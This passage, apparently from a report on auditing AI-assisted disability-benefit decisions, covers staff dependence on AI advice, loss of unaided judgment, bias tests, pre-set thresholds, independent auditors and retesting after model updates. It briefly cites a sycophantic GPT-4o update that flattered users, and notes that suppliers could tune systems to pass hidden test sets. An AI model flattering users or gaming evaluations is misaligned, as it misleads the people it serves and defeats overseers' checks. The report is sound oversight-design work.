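Office C, also invented, has the same caseload and a system that is right in 950 cases. The advice has no slant, and claimants who appeal get a prompt, fresh decision. But the staff follow every recommendation and can no longer decide a claim without one. C therefore gets 950 decisions right, fewer than A but more than B.

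C's staff have lost their independent judgment, so C is captured under the definition used so far. Its defenders could say that the definition is too strict, because C makes 50 errors where its staff used to make 200, and the people who hear its appeals can still judge a claim. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that effective oversight often has to be spread across people, layers and organisations. An operator may check individual outputs while an expert reviews borderline cases and developers watch for changes over time. Gan and Gan likewise accept that an office may need little or no human reserve if a second check remains, if it can safely delay decisions, or if outside experts can step in before the next decision that matters.

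The first reason to call C captured is that nobody appeals some of its errors, including nearly all wrongful grants. If the system became less accurate in March, C's staff would pass on the extra errors without noticing. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI may destroy the expertise needed to oversee it.

Gan and Gan simulate how this can happen without any carelessness. In their model, an organisation checks work with the help of an automated checker, bears the full cost of every error it misses, and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. With the best of three checkers, it detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. Because the checker is so good, the organisation stops routine practice, and when the checker fails, the organisation at first detects only 21.5%. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These simulated results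 depend on the costs and rates of forgetting that Gan and Gan assumed.

C could promise to retrain its staff if the system failed, but training takes time. Suppose staff lose 10% of their ability each month and new training takes four months to help. An office that needs a certain level of ability throughout must then start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times that level, but C starts with almost no ability.

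The two verdicts rest on different standards. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors over the long run than the one with the weakest (8.8% against 15.0%), but more while the checker is out of action (41.3% against 23.0%). Someone who judges C by its average performance will accept its dependence, but someone who thinks every claimant is owed a minimum standard, even while the checker is out of action, will not. Holding the organisation with the best checker to such a minimum, by requiring it to detect at least half of all errors during any failure, raised its costs by about 15%.

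For disability benefits, the minimum standard seems the better test, because a good year for other claimants does not help someone who was wrongly refused during a failure. But C could meet it without retraining everyone. Suppose outside assessors recheck 100 random decisions a month without using the AI, and raise the alarm if they find ten or more errors. If the system's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, they would have about a 94% chance of raising the alarm in the first month. If C can also hold back decisions until those assessors have dealt with them, its dependence is deep but acceptable, because the institution can still judge claims without the AI even though its staff have lost their judgment. Without such an arrangement, C is captured, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

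### From results to remedies

The table treats each pattern separately because an investigator should not average the tests into a single score. Office C would do well on such a score, since its even-handed advice and working appeals would offset the missing skill.

| Pattern of results | Verdict it supports | Innocent explanation to rule out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High follow rate, mostly correct overrides, no problem on other tests | Accurate dependence | An unusually easy set of files | Keep the system and repeat the tests |
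| Overrides do more harm than good, no problem on other tests | Poor use of advice, not capture | Staff are rightly avoiding the more harmful kind of error | Tell staff how accurate the system is and where it fails |
| An irrelevant detail shifts the advice, but staff correct it | Slanted advice that has not yet captured decisions | Random variation, or a detail that is legally relevant | Remove the detail or correct the system |
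| An irrelevant detail shifts both advice and decisions | Capture through slant | As above, or staff who already leaned the same way | Correct or replace the system and reopen affected cases |
| Staff miss planted errors but decide well alone | Over-reliance, and capture if it persists | Too little time, or a laborious rejection form | Allow more time, make rejection easier and give feedback |
| Unaided accuracy falls further than in offices without AI | Capture through lost judgment | New staff, harder files or low effort | Regular unaided practice and retraining |
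| Re-review finds many wrongful refusals that appeals missed | Capture through reduced contestability | Appeals still under way, or mistakes by the reviewers | Clearer reasons, help with appeals and a search for similar cases |
| Staff always follow sound advice, appeals work, skill has gone | Disputed, as in C | Someone outside the office can detect a failure in time | An outside reserve that the office tests, or a minimum of unaided work |

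Overriding more often is not among the remedies, because A and B override equally often. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about correction rates and recommends reading individual cases as well. An investigator who read B's 34 harmful overrides might find that one assessor made 25 of them, in which case the office would need to talk to her before retraining everybody.

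Nuclear licensing rules offer a model for setting the minimum amount of unaided work. Gan and Gan describe how American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and every operator takes an annual test. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, but with the minimum based on how many errors they need to detect rather than on hours. The office also has to record this unaided work. The US aviation regulator encouraged airline pilots to fly by hand more often, but government auditors later found that the regulator could not easily tell how often they did.

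Some remedies conflict with other aims. For example, logging conflicts with privacy, and unaided practice with accuracy. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) recommend looking for measures that serve several aims at once.

### Setting thresholds before testing

Whoever sets the thresholds after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. In the ICO's *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator tells organisations to write down the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. For offices A and B, the investigator might have written that any of these results would count as a sign of capture:

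- swapping an irrelevant detail changes the share of recommended refusals by more than three points, and by more than twice the standard error;
- unaided accuracy falls by more than five points compared with similar offices that have no AI;
- staff catch fewer than half as many planted errors as assessors who see the same files without advice;
- appeals reverse fewer than half of wrongful refusals before the claimant's next rent payment.

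The numbers should reflect how much harm the office is willing to tolerate, so a hospital might choose stricter ones.

The plan also needs a rule for unclear results. Suppose accuracy in similar offices without AI did not change, and the investigator measured unaided accuracy on 1,000 files before the system arrived and another 1,000 now. The 95% interval for the change in A's accuracy then runs from a rise of 2.5 points to a fall of 4.5, which is within the five-point limit. B's runs from a fall of about six points to a fall of 14, which is outside it. With only 400 files each time, A's interval would extend past the limit to a fall of almost seven points. The investigator should then report the result as unclear rather than conclude that A had passed.

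### False alarms

Because one sign is enough for a verdict of capture, each additional test raises the chance of a false verdict. If a sound office takes three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will fail at least one about 14% of the time. An investigator who swaps 20 details has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" shift in a system with no slant.

One solution is to demand stronger evidence from each test. With 20 swaps, lowering the allowed chance of a false alarm in each test from 5% to 0.25% brings the overall chance back to about 5%. But the investigator would need almost twice as many files to have the same chance of detecting a real slant.

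Treating the first result as provisional and repeating the test on new files often takes less work. A chance result has only about a 2.5% probability of reaching significance again in the same direction. The outside assessors in office C can use the same approach. Their monthly check would give a false alarm in about 3% of months, and almost 30% of years would have at least one, so they should first respond to an alarm by checking another 100 files.

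### Starting with the cheapest tests

Most investigators can't afford to run every test at once, and a sensible order follows from what each one costs:

1. Read the existing logs. These give the follow rate, the time spent on each file and the reasons for overrides, if the office has recorded them.
2. Check the overridden cases, which in B means only 40 files. A result as bad as six out of 40 would occur by chance about four times in a million.
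3. Run a swap test. It needs computer time and some care in choosing the files, but it affects no claimant.
4. Re-review refusals. At an hour per file, rechecking all 400 would take 400 hours, so a larger office would use a random sample.
5. Plant errors. At one file in 50, an office that decides 1,000 claims a quarter needs nine months to plant 60.
6. Test people without the AI. To collect 1,000 unaided decisions in a year, the same office would have to hide the recommendations on one day in four and pay someone to review the results.

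B would fail at the second step. C would pass the first four, with a follow rate of 100% as the only warning sign, because it has no overrides to check, it shows no slant, and its appeals work. An investigator who stops when the easy tests find nothing will therefore miss the kind of loss that makes C a hard case.

This order should change in two cases. If people may be losing money they need now, the re-review should come first. An office that is about to buy a system should measure unaided accuracy first, because it can't get this baseline later.

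### Who should run the tests

Organisations that choose their own examiners can get falsely favourable reports, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants and had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

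Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors by lottery to a random half of the plants and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Technicians rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants also reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

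Benefits offices face temptations similar to those in pollution reporting, although pollution readings are easier to verify than decisions about disability. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia's welfare agency had to recheck a sample of its own decisions on food assistance, and the federal government paid bonuses to states with low error rates. The agency hired a consultant who trained its reviewers to use "whatever means necessary" to find decisions correct, and to find a reason to drop a case from the sample if they could not. The agency admitted that this had biased its reviews between 2010 and 2015, and that it had wrongly received bonuses for three years.

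Dropping cases from the sample can greatly lower the reported error rate. If B's reviewers removed 40 of the 60 wrongful refusals, they would report 20 errors in 360 files, or 5.6%, instead of 15%. An outside body should therefore draw the sample, and reviewers should account for every file in it.

Neither the supplier nor the managers who bought the system should choose the testers or decide what they publish. A national audit office or an ombudsman could do both. Small offices without access to one could recheck each other's files, as long as they use different AI systems. Staff who report problems also need protection. Virginia's reviewers objected, and the agency admitted that their manager pressured and intimidated them into using the consultant's methods.

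### Repeating the tests after an update

A verdict applies to one version of a system. Suppose an update to A's system corrects 30 of its 50 errors but introduces 15 new ones. The system is now right in 965 cases, up from 950, and the supplier can truthfully advertise an improvement. But if all 15 new errors wrongly refuse people with chronic pain, the update has also introduced a slant. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research showing that language models can get worse at particular cases while improving on average.

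*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases and running it again whenever the model, its instructions, the way it searches documents or the documents change. An office's set could include ordinary claims, swapped pairs and cases that the system once got wrong. The office should hide the set from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the system to pass it, and add some new cases each time it runs the tests.

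The office can't rely on the supplier to announce every change. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers are now using. Changes can also be brief. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after three days, so an annual test would probably have missed it. Running a small part of the fixed set every day costs little and would give the office a better chance of noticing such changes.

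Staff need to be tested on a different timetable, because they can lose skill while the software stays the same. An annual unassisted test is reasonable for most offices. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases can reveal a large gap in ability but not the small loss over a short period, so testing more often would mostly measure noise. The planted-error test is also worth repeating after any major update. A's staff may catch 65% of errors because they have learned where the old version fails, which may not help much with the new one.
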